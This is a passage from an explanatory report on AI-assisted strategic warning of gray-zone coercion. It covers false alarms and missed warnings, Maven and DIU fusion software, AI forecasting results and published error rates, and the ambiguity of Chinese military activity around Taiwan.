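# False alarms and escalation risk in AI-assisted strategic warning of gray-zone coercion

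## Strategic warning, gray-zone competition and automated alerts

Strategic warning is notice to national leaders that a serious hostile act may be coming, early enough for them to change policy. Intelligence services made it a separate job after the Second World War, in response to the attack on Pearl Harbor and concern about the Soviet Union. For most of the time since, analysts have done it by reading and debating reports. Governments are now building software to do part of the reading. It combines satellite images, ship and aircraft tracks, intercepted signals, economic data and news, and raises an alert when the overall pattern resembles the start of a hostile act.

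Such an alert is a false positive, or false alarm, if the rival is not preparing the hostile action. A miss occurs when the rival is preparing the action but there is no alert. A false positive may lead a government to take precautions that its rival reads as a threat, while a miss may leave it without precautions. A change that makes one mistake rarer will often make the other more common, so it makes sense to study them together.

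### Strategic and tactical warning

Tactical warning reports an attack that is imminent or under way, as when a radar operator picks up incoming aircraft. Strategic warning comes earlier and is vaguer. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes the craft in detail. It is a condensed version of the classified textbook that Cynthia Grabo wrote in the early 1970s after some twenty-five years as a US warning analyst. She defines strategic warning as a judgement that military action is probable at some point, perhaps weeks or months off, without implying how soon. She admits that the line between the two blurs. For example, she is not sure whether a warning on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia began, would have been strategic or tactical.

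Both kinds of warning preceded Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead. On 19 February, days before the first bombardment, field hospitals went up near the border, which Copple counts as tactical warning. The invasion still surprised France and Germany because they did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious.

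Warning depends on the listener as well as the evidence. Grabo holds that a warning does not exist until it reaches a policymaker who knows he has been warned, and the National Intelligence University (2024) likewise treats warning as explicit communication meant to prompt an informed response. Warning is also always probabilistic, since nobody can prove in advance what a government will decide.

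*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) applies "strategic warning" to the radars and satellites that detect missile launches. In Grabo's terms, that is tactical warning.

### The indications-and-warning method

In the traditional method, analysts list what a rival would have to do before an attack, watch for those things, and report when they change. Each entry is an indicator, an observable event or condition that should appear or change if the rival is preparing a given action. Grabo distinguishes an indicator from an indication, which is information that the step is happening. For example, "the army calls up reservists" is an indicator, and a report that reservists in one district got their papers on Tuesday is an indication.

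American agencies began to write such lists in about 1948, drawing on three kinds of knowledge. The first is logic and long precedent, since any army has to supply its troops, move them or at least alert them, and give the order to attack. The second is the rival's military doctrine. The third is what the rival did in its last war or crisis. The invasion of Czechoslovakia, for example, led analysts to refine a number of entries for the Soviet Union and its allies. A list may break "mobilization of manpower" into a dozen separate steps.

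Reports arrive late and out of order, so Grabo recommends that analysts keep a running chronology and file each item under the day it happened, not the day it came in. They may then see that steps that looked unrelated began at about the same time. The analysts then judge how likely an attack is and tell the people who can act.

Grabo concludes that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will." She writes that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the items on a full list, and that intelligence collection will detect fewer still. Timing can also mislead, as some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, then waited there for more than three months. She also estimates that things are normal about 95 per cent of the time, so a daily report of "nothing unusual" will usually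 be right even if the analyst has no current information.

Still, the method relies mainly on detecting a large military buildup. Grabo calls this often the single most important sign of intent, because buildups are expensive and states do not ordinarily pay for one without expecting to use it. A buildup is also hard to hide completely and has few innocent explanations, so preparations for an invasion will be at least partly recognizable beforehand.

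### Why gray-zone pressure strains the method

Gray-zone competition is pressure between states that stays below open armed conflict, such as patrols, large exercises, cyber intrusions, trade restrictions and sabotage that is hard to attribute. Much of it aims at coercion, which is the use of threats or limited harm to make another government change its behaviour. Some of it does not; a patrol, for example, may have no coercive aim.

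American intelligence agencies had no agreed definition of the gray zone before the National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024). The lexicon places the gray zone above peaceful diplomacy and commerce and below armed conflict, and reserves the term for coercive or subversive acts that break international norms or exploit their absence. Earlier definitions mostly set the lower boundary at "ordinary statecraft" without defining it. A companion estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Conflict in the Gray Zone* (2024), forecasts that such acts will become more frequent, more varied and more damaging through 2030.

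According to the warning literature reviewed in *A warning system for hybrid threats* (Rietjens, 2020), a good indicator should be predictive, diagnostic (favouring one explanation over the others), unambiguous and collectible. Rietjens finds that Cold War indicators largely met these criteria, but that indicators of hybrid threats, a related term for mixed military and civilian pressure, often do not. In 2016, the US Army's special operations command (USASOC) similarly complained that existing indicators dealt mainly with states that could field large conventional or nuclear forces, and that the gray zone needed its own indicators.

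*Hybrid threats as a new 'wicked problem' for early warning* (Cullen, 2018) points out that states design hybrid threats to fall below the target's thresholds for detection and response. The acts themselves also make warning difficult, and *Warning for the Gray Zone*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the problems as time, attribution and intent. A Russian official's visit to a European capital is unremarkable, and only a run of such visits, alongside coercive business deals, would suggest a campaign. That pattern takes months to emerge. Attribution takes longer still if officials want to be 95 to 99 per cent certain before they authorise a response. CSIS thinks that standard is unrealistic and suggests something nearer 80 per cent.

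Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. The National Intelligence Council distinguishes military exercises from military provocations by their primary purpose, which is training for an exercise and eliciting a response for a provocation. Both may involve the same ships, waters and manoeuvres, and satellite images do not show purpose. The Council adds that Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean leaders regard some of what the United States calls gray-zone activity as routine and legitimate, and think the United States does the same to them.

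These features can lead to both false alarms and missed warnings. If analysts treat every small act as a possible indicator, they will constantly find indications in ordinary competition. If they wait for something large, a patient rival can advance in steps too small to qualify, each of which becomes the baseline for judging the next. The older method can still help, though. China's island-building in the South China Sea was physical and slow, and satellite images revealed it well enough.

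### Six steps, and one invented exercise

Copple uses a four-link chain from the strategy scholar Thomas Mahnken: the enemy acts and intelligence collects the evidence or fails to; analysts interpret it; decision-makers choose whether to act; and their action turns out right or wrong. An automated system adds links to the middle of this chain, and in a crisis the chain continues beyond one's own decision, so it helps to separate six steps.

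1. Indicators. Sensors, agents and public sources supply observations.
2. Fusion. Software or analysts combine several sources or indicators into one picture or score.
3. Threshold. When the score passes a set level, the alert threshold, the system notifies people or starts a procedure.
4. Human review. Analysts check the alert. If it survives, it goes to national-level review by senior officials who can change military readiness, diplomacy or public policy.
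5. Response. The government acts, or decides not to.
6. The rival's reaction. The rival observes whatever part of the response is visible, and interprets it.

In an invented case, two states claim the same island, which the smaller one governs. The larger one announces a ten-day naval exercise in the surrounding waters. Satellite images show landing ships loading at two ports, and tracking data show tankers and coastguard cutters on their way. Customs officers in the larger state start holding up the island's fish exports, and its state media run stories about historic rights. The smaller state's software combines all this into a score of 74 out of 100. Because the threshold is 70, the software alerts a duty officer. Analysts then review the alert, and by evening ministers are meeting to decide what to do.

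Suppose the rival plans to keep its fleet in place after the tenth day and turn back ships bound for the island until the smaller government cancels a defence agreement. Then the alert is correct and gives about a week's warning.

The exercise could also be routine, and larger than last year's because the navy has new crews to train. The customs officers may have found contaminated fish, and the newspaper stories may mark an anniversary. In that case the alert is a false positive, even though every item that went into the score was true.

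Changing one detail of the scenario produces a missed warning. The rival plans the same blockade, but it has held the same exercise every autumn for five years. The fleet looks ordinary compared with those years, so the score stops at 55 and nobody gets a call. Something close to this happened in 1973. Copple recounts that Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal from the late 1960s, which accustomed Israeli analysts to an annual surge of troops. About a week before it attacked, Egypt announced that four divisions of reservists would join that year's exercise, then publicly announced that 20,000 reservists had gone home. Israel had planned to start calling up its own reserves at least two days before a war, but instead issued a partial call-up on the morning of the attack.

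In a fourth ending, the alert sounds, the smaller state sends patrol boats and makes some telephone calls, and the fleet sails home on the tenth day. The alert may have been false, or the response may have deterred a blockade. Grabo insists that a peaceful outcome does not show that nobody intended to attack: the United States refrained from bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba in 1962 only because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. She also finds crises that fade away less useful for writing indicator lists, since some doubt always remains about what the preparations were for. The same doubt affects software trained on past crises, because someone has to label each case as a real threat or a false one.

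### Three kinds of error

A government can overreact to an alert because of any of three errors. The reported event may not have happened, because the supposed landing ships were car ferries or someone had faked the tracking data. Analysts may have misread the purpose of a real event, such as by mistaking a fleet's training exercise for preparation to attack. Or the warning may have been right but the response excessive, as when a rival plans a few days of harassment by coastguard cutters and the smaller state mobilises its army.

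These problems need largely different remedies. Better sensors and checks on where each item came from will expose the car ferries. They help much less when a ship's purpose is misread, because a sharper picture of a landing ship does not show why it is there. Making the warning system more accurate will not prevent an excessive response, because such a response is not a false positive.

Misses can be divided in the same way, and Grabo and Copple together provide an example of each kind. Collection failed in 1962, when the Soviet Union prepared thousands of troops and their equipment for Cuba and, in Grabo's account, not even a rumour of the movement inside the country reached the West. In 1973 Israel observed the Egyptian troops but mistook their activity for an exercise. On 15 November 1950 an American interagency committee judged major Chinese intervention in Korea likely, but no one halted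 the advance of American and allied forces before the Chinese offensive of 26 November. Grabo counts the Korean case as a failure of warning because nobody acted on the judgement. Since warning can fail at any of these stages, a verdict of "success" or "failure" leaves out much of what happened, and Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues for a spectrum of outcomes instead.

### What an alert sets in motion

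The harm a false positive can do depends heavily on what the alert triggers. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singapore research school, distinguishes between internal alerting, reversible readiness, visible military movements, public signalling and alliance commitments. If ministers only meet in response to a score of 74, a false alarm wastes an evening and the rival probably never learns of it. If they move missile batteries to the coast instead, the rival's analysts have to explain the movement, and may well list it as a preparation for attack.

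Officials who sit through enough pointless meetings will stop coming or stop listening. A meeting is also not always enough. Ministers who were still conferring while the fleet closed in would have been warned but unprepared, and Phua accepts that delay is sometimes the greater risk. But convening people and moving forces have different drawbacks, and a single threshold that triggers both does not account for that difference.

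### What is documented and what is inferred

The history of the older method, including its failures, is well documented because surprise attacks tend to lead to official inquiries. Several Cold War nuclear false alarms are also well documented. There is less evidence on AI. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) reported that people still did most of the warning work in the United States and Britain, that agencies had not adopted AI tools on a large scale, and that geopolitical crises were too rare to provide much data for building reliable models. Military use of AI has a longer public record, and by June 2026 Phua could cite the American Maven Smart System, which fuses sensor data and tracks objects.

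The role of such systems in warnings that reach national leaders is mostly secret. Saltini and colleagues say they infer AI's likely place in nuclear warning from military priorities and hints in official documents. No gray-zone crisis on the public record appears to have started with a mistaken AI alert, and Phua says his main example, the Chinese exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, was not an AI crisis. Accounts of how a false alert would pass through review, response and the rival's reaction therefore rely mostly on older warning systems, experiments and analogy.

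## What AI warning systems do today and how well they predict

The Pentagon uses the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence feeds, find targets and direct forces. Maven has the fullest public record of any fusion software, but very little of that record covers how often the software is wrong.

### Maven's inputs, users and outputs

Maven began in 2017 as a project to bring AI into military work. The US government owns the platform, and the software company Palantir develops it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps among Maven's inputs, and American officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, its functions include target management, planning, generative AI and computer vision, which picks out objects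 in images. Users see all of this in one interface.

The number of Maven users has grown quickly. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had about 13,000 accounts, though Breaking Defense (2024) reported that only about 2,500 people logged in regularly. By October 2026 the Marine Corps had bought access for all its commands. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, had ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. Maven has also spread beyond intelligence, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), named after the Pentagon's chief AI officer, lists supply chains and force readiness and disposition among the newer uses.

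Most published results concern targeting. Terrill cites officials who say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. These figures measure speed in a war that had already begun, so they provide little evidence about strategic warning, which depends on judging a rival's intent.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government and took over much of Maven in 2023, has explored using Maven to predict threats. ExecutiveGov reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, accepted that analysts would need some corroboration before they briefed a commander or the president on a predicted threat. A person would therefore check the software's prediction before it reached national-level review.

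Whitworth told a conference that the NGA labels some products "machine-generated" and distributes them without human involvement, according to Breaking Defense. A machine's finding can therefore reach an analyst before any person has looked at it. But none of these accounts of Maven describes a warning score that starts a military procedure.

### A plan for alerts that machines can act on

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, went further in a request to companies that closed on 24 September 2026. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a plan for software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar, other sensor feeds and classified reports into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The software would issue alerts with confidence scores. DIU wants those alerts to work whether an analyst takes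 part in each decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the workflow runs automatically. It also wants a direct data link to other machines to drive automated command-and-control workflows.

DIU does not list those workflows. A workflow might only point a second sensor at the suspicious object, or it might raise the readiness of a defensive system, in which case a false alarm could do far more harm.

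Results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, which suits tactical warning. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the project with missile defence, where operators short of interceptors must decide quickly which incoming objects to shoot at. A coercive campaign may take months to show a pattern, so a government that bought the same architecture for strategic warning would take on the automation without needing its speed.

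As safeguards, DIU requires the software to show its reasoning and record where each piece of data came from and what was done to it. Bidders gain credit for evidence that their software is faster and more accurate than existing systems, but DIU sets no maximum rate of false alarms. Today's missile-warning systems are already partly automatic and leave interpretation to human operators (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*), so the plan would add to existing automation.

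### Reported successes and Chinese purchases

People often cite two systems as evidence that AI can predict attacks. The US military used Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and a system from the company Rhombus Power reportedly forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention both in a single sentence as demonstrations of what AI could offer, but that sentence doesn't give either system's inputs, warning rule or measure of accuracy.

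Without those details, it is hard to give either case much weight. A correct forecast of one invasion is a single true positive, and judging the forecaster also requires knowing how many invasions it predicted that never came. American and British intelligence services also foresaw the invasion, so the Rhombus forecast, even if accurate, does not show that the software detected something people had missed. Raven Sentry predicted insurgent attacks, which happen often enough to give a model many examples to learn from and its users frequent chances to check it. A government watching for a blockade has few past cases to train a model on and few chances to check its forecasts.

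China's military wants similar tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters from news, social media and business data. One was for a system that would tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict their "future direction". At least one was for a tool to help commanders plan a response to major international events, which would put the prediction and the proposed response close together.

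These are requests, so they do not show what the army received or whether it worked. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as a sign of experimentation and prototyping. The collection also excludes classified material. It is still reasonable evidence of Chinese intent, and it means that in a future crisis both governments may be using software to interpret each other's actions.

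### The April 2025 assessment

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy made the most direct attempt to find out whether such tools work, in a study for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, and CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of research and, between September and December 2024, interviewed officials who produce or use conflict models, academics, engineers and suppliers of open-source intelligence. They sorted the models into three types.

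| What the model predicts | How far ahead | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A country's risk of political instability, as a score | Years | Often tells analysts what they already know |
| The outcome of an expected event, such as an election | Weeks to months | Needs plentiful, well-labelled data |
| Where an event will happen | Days to weeks | Covers only small areas, such as the Taiwan Strait |

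The invented island exercise falls between these types. A yearly risk score would show that the smaller state's dispute with its neighbour is dangerous, which its government already knows. A location model would track the landing ships closely, but only for the last week or so, when the fleet is already at sea. The government wants to know whether a particular exercise will turn into a blockade, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found no system that was consistently accurate at predicting such "flashpoints", their term for the points at which a crisis breaks out.

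Data on conflict are scarce and inconsistent. Most collections of conflict events hold only dozens or hundreds of samples, while modellers would like tens of thousands. Weather forecasters can treat a cyclone as an extreme version of an ordinary storm and learn about one from the other, but a rare political crisis is not simply a larger version of an ordinary dispute. Researchers have also collected very little data on what calms a crisis down, which probably contributes to false alarms, because a model trained mostly on what precedes violence has little chance to learn what prevents it.

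The other obstacle is that outcomes depend on the decisions of individuals. A leader may act on impulse, follow one adviser over another or hide a plan, and even good secret intelligence may not reveal which. People no agency would think to watch can also matter, such as the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Some interviewees doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict begins. Others thought it could usefully track the build-up of risk, or quickly work out the possible consequences after a shock. On either view, the output would be one more piece of data for an analyst to compare with others.

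### Forecasting results since then

Balakrishnan and colleagues warned that the technology was changing fast, and it has since become much better at general forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same questions. A score below zero means that the bots did worse. The team of the ten best bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, soon after the study appeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −1.25 for spring 2026 and −0.26 for that summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance.

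On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, so even a small state could afford a good general forecaster. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of the questions came from ACLED, a database of political violence.

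These results warrant some caution. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. The human entrants in the Metaculus Cup were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likens the tournament wins to exhibition results. Bots also vary widely in quality, and Wilson found that a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals. Even so, the evidence no longer supports the assumption that people forecast world events much better than the best software does.

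*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on something closer to a real warning problem. The models received only the news available at each of eleven moments early in the Middle East conflict, between 27 February and 6 March 2026. The war began after their training data ended, so they could not have learned the outcome in training. Some models anticipated escalation before the fighting started. They reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about political signals among many governments, a weakness that matters for gray-zone warning because much of the difficulty there lies in reading signals.

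Li and colleagues did not aim to measure forecasting skill, and their design could not produce a false-alarm rate. They studied one crisis, which they chose because it had become a war. A model that predicts escalation in every crisis would have appeared accurate in February 2026, and its error would show only when tested on crises that did not escalate.

### Why general skill may not carry over to coercion

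Tournament questions cover a wide range of subjects. In its spring 2026 contest, Metaculus asked about elections, health, sport and cryptocurrencies as well as geopolitics, and its typical examples include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A system can therefore have a high average score and still perform poorly on the few questions that matter for warning.

A forecaster can score well without ever warning anyone. Suppose a rival blockades the island in one month out of a hundred, and a forecaster states the probability at the start of each month. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the blockade happens, 0 if it does not). Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. One who answers 1 per cent every month gets 0.0099, which looks excellent. A second forecaster answers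 1 per cent in 95 of the months and 30 per cent in the other five, one of which is the month of the blockade. Ministers would much prefer the second forecaster, whose score of 0.0086 is better by only about a thousandth of a point. In an average with hundreds of questions about oil prices and company filings, that difference would be negligible. Metaculus uses other scoring rules, but averaging creates the same problem there.

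Forecasters also generally do well by predicting that little will change. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. In a warning system, this approach would reduce false alarms, but it would also help a rival disguise a real blockade as an exercise it had repeated every autumn.

Tournament entrants also receive a question that already identifies what to worry about and by when, such as "Will the fleet turn back ships before 1 November?" Warning analysts have to think of the question themselves, and in the gray zone they may disagree afterwards about whether the answer was yes. They also face an opponent who benefits from their mistakes. Unlike Tesla, which has no particular reason to disguise its deliveries from forecasters, a government planning a blockade has good reason to make its fleet look ordinary.

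After an alert, ministers need to know what the rival will do if they send patrol boats and what it will do if they do not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute first tested them, about a year before the piece was written. Experts there expected gradual improvement and still rated the systems below top superforecasters. A new test is in preparation.

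Forecasters with good overall records can still nearly all err in the same direction on one subject. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In summer 2026 they put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, within the year at only 5 per cent. Coercion may or may not be another such subject, and rare events provide few chances to test either human analysts or software. The 2026 results are therefore a good reason to test AI on warning, but they are not a substitute for that test.

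### Published error rates

None of these public accounts of Maven, the DIU project, Raven Sentry, Rhombus Power or the Chinese tools gives a false-alarm rate. Some research models do have error figures, which at least show what a useful disclosure would contain.

The clearest example is *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), which covers 22 countries, most of them in conflict. The task was to predict whether deaths from armed conflict over the next 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level. This happened in 132 of the 660 test cases. The best simple model used eleven facts about recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, without identifying the country. The published figures imply that it raised about 256 alarms, 78 of them right and 178 false, and missed 54 escalations.

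Those numbers give two different "false-alarm rates". The model raised an alarm in about 34 per cent of the cases without an escalation, and about 70 per cent of its alarms were false. A supplier could quote either figure. The first sounds much better, and it depends less on how common escalation is. Escalation occurred in one in five test cases. If it occurred in one in a hundred and the model otherwise performed equally well, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be right.

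Raising an alarm in every case would have caught all 132 escalations, but 80 per cent of the alarms would have been false. The model reduced that share to 70 per cent but missed about four in ten escalations. Whether this is an improvement depends on what actions an alarm triggers.

Nemkova also tested two language models, and both did worse overall. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage for their level of violence. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage for their level of violence, so it missed all five real escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Both models are old and received only a country's name and a date, plus a short trend in violent events in a second test, so they are a poor guide to what a 2026 system with current news can do. But the results show that a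 model can base its forecasts on the country alone and give the same answer every month, which a buyer could easily check for.

*Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) covers an activity closer to the gray zone. It predicts cyber incidents over the following 30 days, using political information to gauge attackers' motives and network data to gauge how well organisations protect themselves. It includes curves that plot the share of real incidents caught against the share of quiet cases that set off a false alarm, at every possible threshold. A government can use such a curve to see how many more false alarms it must accept to catch more attacks. Cyber incidents are common enough for researchers to draw these curves, but blockades are much rarer.

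Governments may hold better figures in secret, but there is some reason to doubt that they are thorough, at least in the United States. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Pentagon policy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and that a June 2026 presidential memorandum called for reliable AI but did not name an office to ensure it or direct money to the work. They argue that deployment has outpaced the capacity to evaluate models. If the model inside a warning system changes several times a year, testers will have to remeasure the system's error rate each time, with very few real crises to test it on.

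## Why routine competition can look like coercion

Even an excellent forecasting model relies on observations, and in gray-zone competition most observations fit several explanations. A fleet that puts to sea may be training, signalling to a foreign government, impressing an audience at home, pressuring a neighbour or preparing for war. The Taiwan Strait is the best-documented example. China claims Taiwan and operates aircraft and ships near the island almost every day, and Taiwan's defence ministry publishes a daily count.

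### One fleet, five explanations

In early November 2026 China sent an unusually large fleet into the western Pacific without announcing an exercise. A Taiwanese security official put the fleet at more than 100 navy and coastguard vessels and said the drills included simulated attacks on cities, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves de guerra chinas* (2026) reports that Taiwan also counted 49 Chinese aircraft in 24 hours, the most in a day so far that year. China said its aircraft carrier was on routine exercises not directed at any country.

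There is some evidence that the drills were for training, since the ships came from three regional commands that rarely sail together and would need the practice, and a foreign intelligence source said China normally holds drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer. The timing also suits a signal, because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen later that month. The Taiwanese official called the drills intimidation, which would make them coercion. World Journal's *中國罕見3戰區水面兵力協同行動* (2026) reports that two Washington think tanks saw a rehearsal for isolating Taiwan, with one group of ships between the island and Guam and another close around the island. A domestic purpose seems the least likely of the five, because a government that wants approval at home usually announces what it is doing.

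Specialists disagree on how many events took place. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M’Ba and Ho, 2026) describes the activity as one of China's largest exercises in the region. *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang, 2026) concludes that several separate operations probably overlapped. Software that adds up all the ships will report a campaign that nobody planned if Yang is right, while software that explains each group of ships separately will miss a real campaign if Morris, M’Ba and Ho are right.

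A naval exercise can be both training and coercion. Carraway (2026), in *Weishe on the Water*, argues that Chinese naval exercises and deployments are instruments of coercion. A fleet that practises surrounding an island also gets better at it, whatever its commanders intend. A model that must assign the fleet a single purpose may therefore be partly wrong whichever it picks.

### What the counts show

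Taiwan's narrower air count covers Chinese military aircraft that cross the strait's informal median line or enter Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where it monitors traffic but does not claim sovereignty. The total rose from 1,703 in 2023 to 3,070 in 2024, according to National Security Bureau figures reported in Taipei Times (2025). The defence ministry put the 2025 total at about 3,760 and counted about 2,640 warship sorties that year, up from 2,470 (Taipei Times, 2026).

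The number of flights then fell by about half. *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), which uses a broader count of every Chinese military aircraft detected around the island, reports 2,264 sorties in the first ten months of 2026, down from 4,569 in the same period a year earlier. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports another 294 in November, the highest monthly total of the year.

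At sea, the number of warships stayed at around six or seven a day for most of the year. Sightings of "official ships", which are mainly coastguard cutters, never exceeded 46 a month from January to May, but ran between 110 and 165 a month from June to October. A tension score would therefore have fallen in 2026 if it were based mostly on aircraft, but risen sharply if it were based mostly on the coastguard. Connell warns against interpreting a drop in flights as a sign of de-escalation.

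Software can misread these figures if it doesn't account for their definitions. A series from Taiwan's ruling party, reproduced by The Defense Post, jumps from 1,738 flights in 2022 to 4,734 in 2023. But the security bureau's 2023 figure is 1,703, so the jump probably reflects a switch from the narrow count to the broad one. If so, a model trained on that series would treat the switch as a surge in flights.

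Counts also exclude anything outside the area they cover. On Sunday, 8 November 2026, the large fleet was still at sea, but the ministry's bulletin listed an ordinary number of aircraft and ships: four aircraft, six warships and two official ships (The Tribune, *Taiwan detects 4 PLA aircraft, 6 PLAN vessels operating near territory*).

### The named exercises

China has also held a series of large named exercises. It began Joint Sword-2024A on 23 May 2024, three days after Lai Ching-te became Taiwan's president, and described it as punishment for separatism. Over two days it put 46 warships around the island. *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) treats May 2024 as the start of a lasting rise in activity. Joint Sword-2024B followed Lai's National Day speech that October and involved 153 aircraft in a day. Strait Thunder-2025A,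 in April 2025, involved 135 aircraft over two days and rocket fire at targets that included a mock-up of a Taiwanese gas terminal.

By then, an apparent pattern had misled many observers. The "A" in Strait Thunder-2025A suggested that a "B" would follow, and they expected this second exercise after Lai's next National Day speech, but it never took place. Lin and colleagues suggest this was partly because Lai left out the language Beijing most dislikes.

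The next exercise, Justice Mission 2025, took place on 29 and 30 December, after the United States approved a record arms sale to Taiwan. It simulated a blockade and affected 857 international flights. Some of the closed zones around the main ports extended into Taiwan's territorial waters. Dawn's *China launches war games around Taiwan as island vows to defend democracy* (2025) reports that the defence ministry had counted two aircraft and 11 ships in the 24 hours before Taiwan's statement on the first morning. The pattern therefore produced a false alarm in October, and the air count did not indicate that an exercise was coming in December.

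### What would separate an exercise from a blockade or an attack

A good indicator favours one explanation over the others, and most of the dramatic ones do not.

| Observation | Exercise | Quarantine or blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships and cutters surround the island | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed sea areas and live fire | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Civilian ferries gather in a military zone | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
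| Unusual activity at many bases, with large movements of supplies | Limited | Limited | Yes |
| Forces stay after the announced end | Unusual | Yes | Yes |
| Cutters stop merchant ships or turn them back | No | Yes | Possible |

Chinese vehicle ferries in military drill areas are an alarming sight that has become ordinary. *Defense Security Brief* (2026), published by the Taiwanese defence institute INDSR, reports that seven of these ferries sailed south and anchored in a drill area in August 2025. China would need such ships both to carry out an invasion and to practise one.

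Analysts can learn more from supplies and base activity than from flights alone. When Chinese flights near Taiwan stopped for a week in early 2026, some observers wondered whether an invasion would follow. Reed, Walberg and colleagues replied in *All Quiet in the Taiwan Strait?* that even a large exercise would have brought changes in naval deployments, air bases and logistics, and that satellite images and other public sources often reveal such changes. They found no clear signs of any.

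A quarantine is much harder to detect in advance. It uses coastguard and customs powers to control which ships reach the island. *Electronic Warfare and Crisis Stability in the US-China Gray-Zone Competition* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes it from a blockade, which uses military force. The cutters needed for a quarantine are already on station, since China has patrolled east of Taiwan since June 2026. Taiwanese officials fear that the patrols are preparation for a blockade. Only the last row of the table, a cutter turning back a merchant ship, clearly identifies a quarantine, and by then the quarantine has begun.

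This helps resolve a disagreement among American officials described in RUSI's *Taiwan’s Evolving Response to China’s Grey Zone Actions*. The Defense Department expects "unambiguous indicators" before larger hostile action against Taiwan, while Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, calls the Chinese manoeuvres rehearsals. Both can be right if the department means an invasion. The department's forecast is less reassuring for a quarantine. The Korea Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air, sea control nearby* (2026) reported that Taiwan's own 2026 threat review found that China's drills centre on blockade and that China still lacks the means for an amphibious assault.

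### How software learns what is normal

Much warning software includes an anomaly detector, a program that learns the usual range of some activity from past data and flags whatever falls outside it. A simple version averages the past year's daily flights, calculates how much they usually vary, and raises a flag when today's number is too far from the average. The detector needs no examples of blockades, which is a large advantage because there are hardly any. However, it flags events because they are unusual, and an unusual event may be harmless.

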